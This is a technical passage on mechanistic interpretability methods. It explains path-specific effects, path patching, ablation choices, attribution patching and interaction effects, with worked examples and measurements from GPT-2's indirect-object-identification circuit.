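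Computability then follows from the definition:

1. For a given pair of inputs, the reference run fixes the value of every node, so we know what each blocked edge has to carry.
2. The graph has no loops, so we can compute the nodes in order and always have a node's parents before we need them.
3. Each function accepts whatever values we give it. It makes no difference that a parent's new value goes to one reader and its recorded value to another.
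4. Every node therefore gets exactly one new value, and so does the outcome. Subtracting the reference outcome gives the effect.

We can identify a path-specific effect in a network even when there is a recanting witness, because we can run the same network on both inputs. In the AZT case, we could not observe pneumonia in the same patient both with and without the drug. Robins and colleagues considered such a second experiment on the same subject rarely possible. We can do it with a network because the first run does not change the network in a way that could affect the second.

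Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, put the idea into practice by copying nodes. Their example is a two-layer network with layer functions f₀ and f₁:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The output of f₀ has two readers, f₁ and the final sum. Giving each reader its own copy, all the way back to the input, turns this into a function of four inputs:

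G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Each input now belongs to exactly one path. To test whether f₁ uses f₀'s output, we change x₃ and keep the other three inputs fixed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state that the result is exactly the deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect. The method splits a signal according to where it goes, as the nicotine-free cigarette does.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues reach the same conclusion. Although they introduce the recanting witness as a reason to doubt patching, they also prove that inserting a component's clean activation into a run on the reference input computes a path-specific effect, with every path that bypasses the component blocked. The effect can therefore be computed in a network even when a recanting witness would prevent a clinical trial from identifying it.

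Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) come closest to disagreeing. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, they argue that claims about what a model would have output on the same prompt under an unobserved intervention are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. But a researcher who can carry out the intervention does observe its result. In the paper's own example, about what makes a model refuse a request, they accept a conclusion about a single run of the network and deny only that it extends to other inputs.

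Their objection is stronger when the cause is a concept rather than a component. If positive sentiment and a certain topic always occur together in the data, we can compute the effect of changing an activation, but we can't tell whether we changed the sentiment or the topic. The objection also applies to averages. We can compute an effect exactly for one pair of prompts, but when we generalise from a sample of prompts we only have an estimate, which may not hold for prompts of another kind.

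### What the computation leaves open

A path-specific effect has a definite value for every pair of inputs, but someone still has to choose the pair. The reference input sets both the value that the cause changes from and the values that all the blocked edges carry. A different reference prompt can therefore change the effect along a path even if it leaves the component's own output the same.

We separately choose the background, which is the state of the rest of the network while we measure a path's effect. The definition keeps the background in its reference state and lets the change travel only along the open path. We can instead start from the clean run and switch only the chosen path to its reference value, as we did when cutting C's paths one at a time. This swaps x and x* in the formula and flips the sign. The two methods agree for C but not for Pearl's aspirin patient. The drug's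 direct effect on him is 0 if we start from the untreated state, in which he takes no aspirin, and 1 if we start from the treated state, in which he does.

The aspirin case has no recanting witness, because the only node that sends out two different values is the cause itself. So when two backgrounds give different answers, both answers may be identifiable, and we would still have to decide which one we wanted.

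*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) counts the possible backgrounds for one path in a network with k paths. Each of the other k − 1 paths can be patched or not, so fully describing the path's causal effect takes 2^(k−1) measurements, one for each background. For head 10.7, which has 52 paths, that is about 2.3 quadrillion measurements per path. Most backgrounds would probably give similar results, but a researcher who reports one number has chosen a single background in which to measure the effect.

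Finally, the paths in a network depend on how we draw its graph, and we can draw the same network in more or less detail. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that merging or splitting nodes leaves the computation unchanged, but it does change which paths count as direct. When Wang and colleagues measured a head's direct effect on the logits, they froze the other heads but let the MLPs recompute. Their direct effect therefore includes any influence that passes only through MLPs. For head 10.7, this covers four of the 52 paths: the edge to the output, the path through the MLP in layer 10, the path through the MLP in layer 11, and the path through both. If we give each MLP its own node, only the first is direct. If one of those MLPs erased part of what the head writes, the head would look weaker on Wang and colleagues' measure than on one that counts only the edge to the output.

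The rescaling factor s raises the same issue. A head's influence on s is part of its direct effect if we treat s as part of the output, but a separate path if we treat s as a node. We can also split an attention head into its queries, keys and values, which turns each edge from an earlier component into three. Two of those edges might help the answer while the third hurts it, and the coarser graph would show only their combined effect.

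### Two uses of "direct" and "indirect"

Researchers who borrow from mediation analysis, as Pearl's line of work is known, usually treat the input as the cause and the component as a mediator. Circuit studies tend to treat the component as the cause. In the terms that Lieberum and colleagues use, changing a node everywhere gives its total effect, and changing only what it sends along one edge gives its direct effect on the node at the other end. The same experiment can thus have two names:

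| What changes | Name when the input is the cause | Name when the component is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The component's whole output | Indirect effect, through the component | Total effect of the component |
| Only what the component sends straight to the output | One part of that indirect effect | Direct effect of the component |
| The input, while the component's output stays fixed | Direct effect, bypassing the component | No counterpart, since the component doesn't change |

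Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the −1.25 they found for head 10.7 an indirect effect, while Lieberum and colleagues would call it a total effect. "A small direct effect" is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the head writes little that bears on the answer, or that little of the input's influence goes around the head.

Treating the component as the cause, instead of the input, also changes the values on the blocked edges. They become the values that later components would have on the clean prompt if only this component's output were different, rather than values from a run on a different prompt.

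The term "natural indirect effect" has two meanings. Pearl measures it with the rest of the system in the reference state. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow an epidemiological convention and measure it with the rest in the clean state. They call Pearl's quantity the pure indirect effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues keep Pearl's meaning but use the clean input as their reference. Their natural indirect effect therefore comes from the same patched run as Vaidvanathan and colleagues', but has the opposite sign.

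## Measuring one path by patching and ablation

Path patching measures a path-specific effect by changing the output of one component, the sender, only in the input to one later component, the receiver. All other components that read from the sender get its normal output. Wang and colleagues introduced the method to trace the IOI circuit back from the model's output.

### One path, step by step

Patching the whole of head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, would tell us that it affects the answer but not how. Suppose we suspect that it works through the queries of the name movers, which help determine where they attend. Head 8.6 is then the sender and these queries are the receivers. The procedure has five steps:

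1. Run the model on the clean input and on a reference input with three unrelated names. Save every activation from both runs.
2. Run the model on the clean input again, but replace the output of head 8.6 with its reference value. Hold all other heads at their clean values and let the MLPs recompute.
3. Save the name movers' queries from this run. They differ from the clean queries only because of head 8.6.
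4. Run the model on the clean input one last time, with the saved queries in place. Head 8.6 has its clean output again, and everything after the queries recomputes.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched clean run, and average over many pairs of prompts. Wang and colleagues used more than 200.

They identified the four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) by doing this for every earlier head. Patching any one of the four caused a significant drop in the logit difference, and patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".

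We measure a head's direct effect on the answer by making the final state of the residual stream the receiver. Wang and colleagues found that patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in this way lowered the logit difference most, while patching the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, raised it. The negative name movers therefore hurt the answer directly as well as overall.

The method also found two components, the duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0, that each help the answer along one path and hurt it along another. They help through the values of the S-inhibition heads, which carry the information that those heads move. They hurt through the keys of the same heads, which affect how strongly those heads attend to the second "John". Wang and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Patching either duplicate-token head as a whole would have mixed the two effects.

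### What to hold and what to recompute

Step 2 holds the heads between sender and receiver but lets the MLPs recompute. This choice determines which paths the experiment measures.

We can see how by adding an MLP to the earlier example. Component C adds 2 to the metric directly and takes away 3 through another head, D. Suppose that an MLP comes after both and erases a quarter of whatever they contribute. C now has four paths to the output: +2 directly, −0.5 through the MLP, −3 through D, and +0.75 through D and then the MLP. If the final sum is the receiver, there are four ways to run the experiment:

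| Head D | MLP | Paths that count | Measured effect of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hold | Direct edge only | +2 |
| Hold | Recompute | Direct edge, and through the MLP | +1.5 |
| Recompute | Hold | Direct edge, and through D | −1 |
| Recompute | Recompute | All four | −0.75 |

The second row corresponds to Wang and colleagues' method, and the last to patching the whole component. Holding the MLP instead of letting it recompute changes the size of the effect, but holding D changes its sign. When paths interact, the result also depends on whether we hold components at their clean or reference values.

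Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reverse the method to test claims about many paths at once. They list the paths that supposedly matter and feed the reference input into all the others. If the list is complete, the output should barely change.

Researchers tried this on induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an induction head predicts "athan". On the standard account, a head in the first layer records at "athan" that the previous token was "N", and the induction head uses that record to find "athan". In a small model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of what the two induction heads did. On this scale, 0% is as inaccurate as claiming that the heads don't matter, and 100% reproduces the model's loss on every example. The figure rose to 73.5% when the researchers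 added paths through other first-layer heads, paths that match longer sequences, and paths by which one of the heads repeats earlier tokens whether or not a sequence recurs.

### Reading the direct effect off the weights

The direct effect of a head doesn't require a patch at all. Because the logits come from a rescaled sum that includes the head's output, we can calculate what the head contributes:

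direct contribution = (W_U[Mary] − W_U[John]) · h / s

Here h is the head's output at the last token, W_U[Mary] and W_U[John] are the unembedding vectors of the two names, and s is the rescaling factor from the clean run. This calculation, called direct logit attribution, gives every component's contribution from one run of the model. Apart from a constant, the contributions add up to the logit difference.

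The formula compares the head with one that writes nothing, whereas a patch compares it with its own output on the reference input. To match the patch, we have to replace h with its clean value minus its reference value. Suppose a head contributes 0.8 on the clean input and 1.0 on the reference input. Direct logit attribution gives +0.8, and patching the head's edge to the output gives −0.2. The head favours Mary on the clean input, but by less than it does on the reference input.

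Wang and colleagues also tested what a head would write if it attended to a single name. They took the residual stream at that name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix (which maps what a head attends to onto what it writes), and converted the result to logits. For all three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, they flipped the sign of the OV matrix, and the name was in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. The weights therefore show that the negative name movers lower the logits of the names they attend to.

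But a head's direct effect doesn't include what later components do with its output. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that direct effects are easy to compute for every component but miss components that act only through others. A component at an earlier token has no direct effect on the prediction at the last token, however important it is.

Patching a whole component has the opposite weakness. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that it cannot distinguish. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads A and boosts or cancels its signal. Path patching can tell them apart, because only the second has a direct path from A to the output. This is how the methods compare:

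| Method | What we change | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the whole component | Its output, for all readers | Net effect |
| Path patching to a later head | Its output, as it reaches that head's queries, keys or values | Effect along the paths through that input |
| Patching the edge to the output | Its output, in the final sum only | Direct effect |
| The same, with MLPs recomputing | Its output, in the final sum and in the MLPs | Direct effect plus paths that pass only through MLPs |
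| Direct logit attribution | Nothing | Direct effect compared with an output of zero, with s fixed |

The rescaling factor s can make the third and fifth methods disagree even when the reference output is zero. Suppose the components add up to 35 in Mary's favour before rescaling, and s is 10, so the logit difference is 3.5. One head accounts for −5 of the 35. If we keep s fixed, removing the head gives 40 / 10 = 4, so its direct effect is −0.5. Now suppose the head's output was cancelling something else in the stream, and removing the head increases s to 12. The logit difference falls to 40 / 12 ≈ 3.33, and the head appears to help by 0.17.

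In this example, s has to grow by more than 14% to reverse the sign. Lieberum and colleagues' results suggest that removing most single heads is unlikely to do this. The risk is greater when researchers remove several large contributors at once. Wang and colleagues recompute the normalisation in their path patching, but they leave the division by s out of their plots of what heads write because including it was complicated and gave similar results.

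### Zero, mean or another prompt

The measured effect also depends on what we put in place of the clean activation. Take a head E whose output is between 1 and 5 on every real prompt, with an average of 2. A later component F responds only if E falls below 1:

F = 1 − E if E is below 1, and otherwise 0

metric = 4 + E + 4 × F

On the clean prompt, E is 3 and the metric is 7. Each kind of ablation gives a different result:

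| Replacement | E | F | Metric | Effect of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 8 | −1 |
| Mean | 2 | 0 | 6 | +1 |
| A prompt on which E is 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | +2 |
| A prompt on which E is 5 | 5 | 0 | 9 | −2 |

Mean ablation shows that E contributes 1 more than usual on this prompt. Resampling compares this prompt with one other, so the sign depends on which prompt we draw. If we average over many draws, the result here approaches that of mean ablation, because F stays at zero throughout. Zero ablation gives a negative effect because removing E takes away the 3 that its direct edge adds but switches on F, which adds 4.

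An average can also remove too much information. Wang and colleagues calculated separate averages for each sentence template, because the same position might hold a verb in one template and a name in another. Averaging over all templates would have removed grammatical information along with the names.

Another option is to add random noise to the input. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the results depend heavily on the amount of noise, and that with slightly too little the model can still recover the right answer. They recommend patching from a similar prompt instead, so that components that do the same thing in both prompts don't show up in the results. Zero ablation would probably pick up those components.

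### States that no input produces

A general objection to these experiments is that an intervention can put the network in a state that no input would produce, and its response may then be weak evidence of how it normally works. Component F is an example. No real prompt takes E below 1, so the path from E to F carries nothing in normal use, yet zero ablation measures an effect of −4 along it.

Using activations from real prompts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The patched head's output occurs on some prompt, but the rest of the network is processing a different prompt, and that combination may never occur in a normal run. Path patching departs further from a normal run because it gives one reader of the head the reference output and the others the clean output, whereas normally every reader receives the same output.

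One reply is that we can find out what one path contributes only by separating it from paths that normally change with it. If we allowed only states that inputs produce, we could not measure most path-specific effects. Also, someone who plans to edit the network by cutting a connection will create the same unusual state that the experiment does.

This justifies asking the question, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer describes normal processing. A better reply is to choose the two prompts so that the patched state stays close to a normal one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show how much difference this can make. They gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which it tends to complete with a larger number, and disturbed the first number in two ways. One was to add random noise, and the other was to substitute a different number. The table shows the probability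 that the completion was a number at all, which was 88.1% without any intervention:

| Heads that received the changed input | Random noise | A different number |
|---|---|---|
| Head 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| Head 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect that heads 5.6 and 6.1 help to recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Noise can disrupt this recognition but swapping in a different number cannot, so using noise to study how the model uses the number's size would identify the wrong heads. They add that nobody can be certain which method is more accurate without knowing the true mechanism.

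Patching only some of the directions within an activation can also mislead researchers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an "interpretability illusion" that can arise from such patches and examines a case in the IOI task.

The problem also affects how researchers score circuits. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) give every head outside a proposed circuit its activation from the reference prompt and measure how much of the logit difference remains. One circuit in GPT-2 large, for a task that requires completing a date with a later year, scored 106.9%. It may have done better than the full model because it left out heads that hurt, or because most of the network was in a state taken from another prompt, which happened to help. The score alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

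The objection is strongest against zero ablation and noise, and weaker against patches between closely matched prompts. If the sign of the effect stays the same across several reasonable reference prompts, it is less likely to be an artefact of one odd combination.

### Scoring thousands of edges

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. Each pair has three edges, into the later head's queries, keys and values. Adding the edge from each head to the output brings the total to 28,656, not counting edges that involve the MLPs. Testing every edge on 200 pairs of prompts would take at least 5.7 million runs.

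In 2023, Conmy and colleagues published ACDC (automated circuit discovery), which patches parts of the network one after another and removes those whose effect is below a threshold. When the parts are edges, the remaining connections form a proposed circuit. Automating the search saves the researcher time, but each test still needs its own run of the network.

Andersen and colleagues warn that circuits found this way can be noisy and may omit components that make the model perform worse. In the original example of C and D, cutting the edge from C to D raises the metric by 3. A rule that keeps only edges whose removal lowers the metric would drop this edge and keep C's direct edge. In the resulting circuit, C would appear only to help.

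Attribution patching avoids the separate runs by using gradients. The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation tells us how much the metric would change for a small change in each of the activation's numbers. We multiply it by the actual change:

estimated effect = (clean activation − reference activation) · gradient on the clean input

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients) give estimates for every component. This matters in large models such as Chinchilla, where a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, according to Kramár and colleagues.

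We can extend the method to edges by multiplying the change in what the sender writes into the residual stream by the gradient at the receiver's input. The change depends only on the sender and the gradient only on the receiver, so we can calculate each once and then combine them for every edge. The estimates for C and D are exact because the example is linear.

In a real network, a gradient-based estimate can be badly wrong when an attention weight is close to its maximum. If only one token's key changes, the attention weight on that token follows an S-shaped curve, which is almost flat at both ends. For example, if the score behind the weight is 6 on the clean input and −2 on the reference input, the weights are 0.998 and 0.119. If the metric gains 4 times the weight, the true effect is 3.51. Attribution patching estimates only 0.08 because it uses the slope at 6, where the curve is almost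 flat.

Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less computation than two extra runs. A more general remedy, based on a technique called integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the reference and clean values. With four evenly spaced points (−1, 1, 3 and 5), the estimate in this example becomes 3.56. This method requires one gradient calculation per point instead of one in total.

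Attribution patching can also fail when a component's effects along different paths have opposite signs. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9, so its net effect is +1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated net effect falls to +0.1, a tenth of its true value.

Kramár and colleagues found neurons that fit this pattern in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, on a prompt about which country Barcelona is in. They examined three neurons that attribution patching had ranked far too low. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, and the third had no direct effect. The median ratio among all neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. If the effects add up, the neuron with the ratio of 12.2 must have indirect effects that offset between 92% and 108% of its direct effect.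 If they offset more than 100%, the neuron would push the answer one way directly and the other way overall. The ratio compares absolute sizes, so it does not show whether this happened.

Their solution, GradDrop, repeats the gradient calculation once for each layer, each time blocking the paths that pass through that layer. When it blocks the layer that causes the cancellation, the hidden effect appears. They don't recommend it for scoring edges, because the two opposing effects belong to different edges and so already have separate scores.

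Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. It found the components with the largest effects using less compute than the other fast methods they tried. They evaluated only how well it ranks components, not whether its estimates of their effects were accurate. They advise using it to shortlist components and then running actual patching on those.

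Accelerated path patching, which Andersen and colleagues proposed in 2025, shortens the list in a different way. It uses a method for making models smaller, which scores each head by its weights and activations and discards those with low scores. A second version scores heads by how much their activations differ between the clean and reference prompts. Ordinary path patching then tests only the heads that at least one version keeps, on average fewer than half of them.

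The comparison of accelerated and ordinary path patching covered five tasks in four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The accelerated version took 60% to 93% less time and 2.45 to 14.87 times less computation. Its circuits kept an average of 70.4% of the full model's logit difference, compared with 76.0% for circuits from ordinary path patching.

The averages conceal large differences in which heads the two methods select:

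| Model and task | Heads found by path patching | Heads found by accelerated version | Share of the first set that it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 21 | 19 | 86% |
| GPT-2 large, IOI | 193 | 92 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gendered pronouns | 125 | 126 | 48% |

In the last case, the accelerated version's circuit kept more of the logit difference (76.9% against 68.7%), even though fewer than half of its heads were in the other circuit. A good score therefore doesn't show that a search has found the same components, let alone the same paths. The first stage doesn't account for whether a head helps or hurts, so it could discard a head with strong opposing effects before path patching begins.

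### What absolute sizes and averages hide

Most of these methods are designed to find the parts that matter, so they often ignore the sign of an effect. Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its effect. By this measure, C's direct edge scores 2 and its edge to D scores 3. These scores correctly show that both edges are important, but they don't show that the two effects oppose each other.

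Andersen and colleagues also select heads by the absolute size of their effect, so a head that hurts the answer can enter their circuits. But they then choose the smallest candidate circuit that keeps at least 75% of the logit difference, if there is one. Leaving out a harmful head makes a circuit smaller and usually improves its score, so this rule tends to favour circuits without harmful heads.

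Wang and colleagues found that a circuit can closely match the model's average logit difference and still be incomplete. Their full circuit's average was 0.46 below the model's. A simpler circuit, which left out the negative name movers, the backup name movers and some other heads, came within 0.1. Its omissions became obvious only when the researchers removed further groups of heads from both the circuit and the model, and the circuit's performance fell much more than the model's.

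Keeping the signs creates a different problem when we average over prompts. If an edge has an effect of +3 on one prompt, −2 on a second and +1 on a third, its average effect is about 0.67, although the average size is 2. Kramár and colleagues measure this loss with a cancellation ratio:

cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of effects| / sum of |effects|

It is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. In this example it is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. They found cancellation was common across 120 pairs of IOI prompts, so they take absolute values before averaging. But taking absolute values doesn't help with cancellation between paths, because C's +2 and −3 have already been added together within each prompt.

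Errors can also cancel when we average the loss over many tokens. In Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' study of induction, one text mentioned "Newport Folk" and later "Newport Jazz". After the second "Newport", the original model predicted "Folk", continuing the earlier sequence. The patched model was worse at induction, so it gave "Jazz" a higher probability and had a lower loss on this token than the original. In an average, such accidental gains offset the damage elsewhere, and a poor account of the mechanism can look accurate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues' 87% could have the same problem, because it compares two averages.

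Researchers sometimes want effects to cancel. Suppose we ask a model which of two animals is bigger, and some component favours whichever animal's name is more common. If half the prompts ask for the smaller animal instead, this component helps as often as it hurts, and its average effect is close to zero. This cancellation is useful if we only want to find where the model stores facts about animals, but it doesn't mean the component does nothing.

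To avoid accidental cancellation, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend metrics such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is never negative, so changes on different prompts cannot offset each other. For the same reason, it does not show whether a patch made the right answer more or less likely. To find opposed paths, we need the signed effect of each edge on each prompt, before averaging.

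## Interaction: when a path's effect depends on the other paths

Even on a single prompt, the size and sign of a path's effect may not be fixed. In the example of C and D, the direct edge added 2 to the metric whatever happened to the path through D, because the two contributions were added together. But if a later part of the network responds to both paths jointly, the effect of one path depends on the signal carried by the other. Statisticians call this dependence interaction, and it can reverse the sign of a path's effect.

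### A direct path that helps or hurts

Suppose that a component reaches the metric by a direct path, c, and by a path through another component, m. A path is active when it carries the component's clean value and inactive when it carries the reference value. The metric takes these values:

| | m inactive | m active |
|---|---|---|
| c inactive | 0 | −3 |
| c active | 2 | −4 |

Activating c raises the metric from 0 to 2 if m is inactive, but lowers it from −3 to −4 if m is active. The direct path therefore adds 2 or subtracts 1, depending on whether m is active. The path m lowers the metric by 3 when c is inactive and by 6 when c is active.

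The net effect of the component is −4, while the effects of the two paths on their own add up to 2 − 3 = −1. The interaction makes up the difference:

interaction = both active − c alone − m alone + neither = −4 − 2 − (−3) + 0 = −3

So −4 = 2 − 3 − 3. The last −3 belongs to neither path, since it appears only when both are active.

A researcher who starts from the reference run and activates c will report that the direct path helps by 2. Another, who starts from the clean run and cuts c, will see the metric rise from −4 to −3 and report that it hurts by 1. Epidemiologists have separate names for the two quantities. In *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, the direct effect is "pure" if the mediator keeps its reference value and "total" if it keeps the value it has under treatment. (This "total" direct effect is not the net effect.)

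Attention heads readily produce interactions, because a head multiplies what it moves by how strongly it attends. Suppose an earlier component affects a head by two paths. The path through the queries raises the head's attention to some token from 0.2 to 0.8, and the path through the values raises that token's value from 1 to 3. The head's output starts at 0.2. The query path alone raises it by 0.6 and the value path alone by 0.4, but together they raise it by 2.2. The interaction is the extra 1.2, which is more than the two separate effects combined.

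The edge from a component straight to the output is a partial exception. The final sum is linear apart from the rescaling factor s, so this edge can interact with other paths only through s. Wang and colleagues used "direct" more loosely, letting the MLPs recompute. A reversal like the one in the table is more likely under that definition, because an MLP can respond to both paths at once.

Pearl values the direct effect of the pill on thrombosis because it describes a stable biological relationship, which does not vary with a woman's chances of becoming pregnant. Path c has no such stable effect, so knowing that it adds 2 in the reference background would not tell us what happens if we cut it in a model running normally.

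### One component in two backgrounds

The same arithmetic applies to a whole component, with the rest of the model in place of the other path. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compare the two directions of patching, which we can call patching in (putting a clean activation into the reference run) and patching out (putting a reference activation into the clean run).

Let x be the clean input, x* the reference input, and M(x) the component's activation on x. Patching in measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), and patching out measures the natural indirect effect (NIE) in Vaidvanathan and colleagues' sense:

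PIE = Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*)

NIE = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x*))

They prove that the two differ by an interaction term:

NIE = PIE + INT

INT = Y(x) − Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)) + Y(x*)

INT has the same form as the interaction between c and m. It measures how much the component's effect changes when everything that bypasses the component switches from its reference state to its clean state. INT is positive when this switch makes the effect more positive.

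PIE and NIE both measure a component's net effect, but in different backgrounds. Both patches change everything the component sends out, along its direct edge and through all later components at once, so neither isolates the effect of a single path. Comparing the two values therefore doesn't show whether a component has opposed paths. Component C, for example, has a net effect of −1 in both experiments, although its paths contribute +2 and −3.

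Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the asymmetry between the two experiments with logic gates. Suppose A and B feed a third component, which adds 1 to the metric only if both are clean (an AND gate). Patching A into the reference run doesn't change the metric, because B is still in its reference state. Patching A out of the clean run lowers the metric by 1, so the interaction is +1. If the component instead adds 1 when either A or B is clean (an OR gate), patching A in raises the metric by 1 and patching it out has no effect, so the interaction is −1. Patching in tests whether a clean activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and patching out tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

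### What controls the size of the interaction

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the interaction:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, and δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it. Ψ maps the residual stream at that point to the metric, and ∇²Ψ is its matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the function curves. The maximum is over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's states in the four runs.

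Both experiments move the component from its reference output to its clean output and record the change in the metric, but they hold the bypass at different values. INT is therefore the change in the metric's slope along the component's direction as the bypass moves, so it depends on the metric's second derivative. For example, let Ψ(z) = z², whose second derivative is 2 everywhere. Suppose the component moves the stream from 0 to 1 and the bypass moves it by 2. Patching in takes the metric from 0 to 1, so PIE is 1. Patching out takes it from 9 to 4, so NIE is 5. The interaction is 4, which equals the component's shift (1) times the bypass's shift (2) times the second derivative (2).

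The interaction is zero if changing the input leaves either the component or its bypass unchanged. It is also zero if their effects on the metric add up, as they do when Ψ is a linear function plus a constant.

Since Ψ includes the metric, a different metric can create an interaction where there was none. Suppose that two components each add 2 to the logit difference, which starts at −4. In logits they don't interact. But the probability of the right name, given a choice between the two names, rises from 0.02 to 0.12 when one component is active and to 0.50 when both are. Each component adds about 0.10 alone and they add 0.48 together, so the interaction is 0.28. This is another reason to prefer the logit difference, though it removes only the curvature from the metric and not the curvature in the network.

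The bound suggests that patching in and patching out should agree when the two prompts are similar, because δ_M and δ_B are then small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking all the attention heads of a model by mean PIE, and again by mean NIE. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means that they are identical:

| Task | How the reference prompt differs | Model | Rank correlation |
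|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One pronoun changes | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Completing a date with a later year | The starting year changes to one ending in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
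| Completing a date with a later year | The starting year changes to one ending in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The pattern broadly fits the prediction, but the gender-bias result shows that a small edit to the prompt doesn't guarantee agreement. The two lowest figures come from larger models, so the choice of background may matter more in models of practical interest, though all the models here are small by current standards.

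Interactions are much rarer in some of the artificial models that researchers use to test circuit-finding methods. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the right circuit is known in advance. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically zero interaction for every component and every pair of inputs. A method that works well on these models may therefore fail on trained ones.

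### Name movers in both backgrounds

The detailed measurements come from GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. The reference prompt in each pair had the same template as the clean prompt, but three unrelated names. These are the average effects of five heads on the logit difference, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets:

| Head | Role | Patched in (PIE) | Patched out (NIE) | Interaction |
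|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | +0.821 (3) | +0.378 (10) | −0.443 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |

Patching in head 9.9 helps more than patching in any other head in the model, but patching it out hurts only about a ninth as much as patching it in helps. In the reference run, the sentence is about other people, and the head's clean output introduces "Mary". In the clean run, other heads also promote "Mary", and some later components change their output when 9.9 is patched out.

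The S-inhibition and induction heads show the opposite pattern, since they matter only in combination with other heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that no name repeats in the reference sentence, so the components that detect repeats have nothing to detect. The sentence also usually contains neither Mary nor John, so steering the name movers from one of its names to another can do little to favour Mary over John.

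The net effect of head 9.6 even changes sign with the background, from positive in the reference run to negative in the clean run. Yet Wang and colleagues found that in the clean run, the direct path from 9.6 to the output strongly favours the right name. If both results hold for the same prompts, the head's other paths must lower the logit difference by more than its direct path raises it. This is a measured example of a head that helps along one path and hurts overall, although its role in the circuit is to supply the right answer.

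These are averages, and the results vary widely across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of PIE was larger than the absolute value of its mean.

### The heads outside the circuit

Interaction can also reverse the effect of a whole group. Of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, 118 are not in the IOI circuit. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated these 118 heads by giving them their activations from the reference prompt, first with the circuit intact and then with the circuit ablated too:

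| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

The outside heads help when the circuit is intact, since ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, but they hurt when the circuit is already ablated, since ablating them then raises it by 1.08. (The last two rows differ by 1.07 because of rounding.) The interaction between the two groups is −2.52. Ablating everything lowered the logit difference less than ablating the circuit alone did, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

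If the intact model's logit difference was close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, ablating the circuit lowers it to about −1.2, which clearly favours John. Ablating everything leaves it at about −0.1, which is almost no preference. This may be because the heads outside the circuit still receive a sentence in which John appears twice, but without the circuit, no component uses that repetition to steer the model away from predicting John.

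Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. Here, that test would show that the outside heads help. Someone who removed the circuit first, to see what the rest of the model does without it, would conclude that the same heads push towards the wrong name.

### Fixing one background

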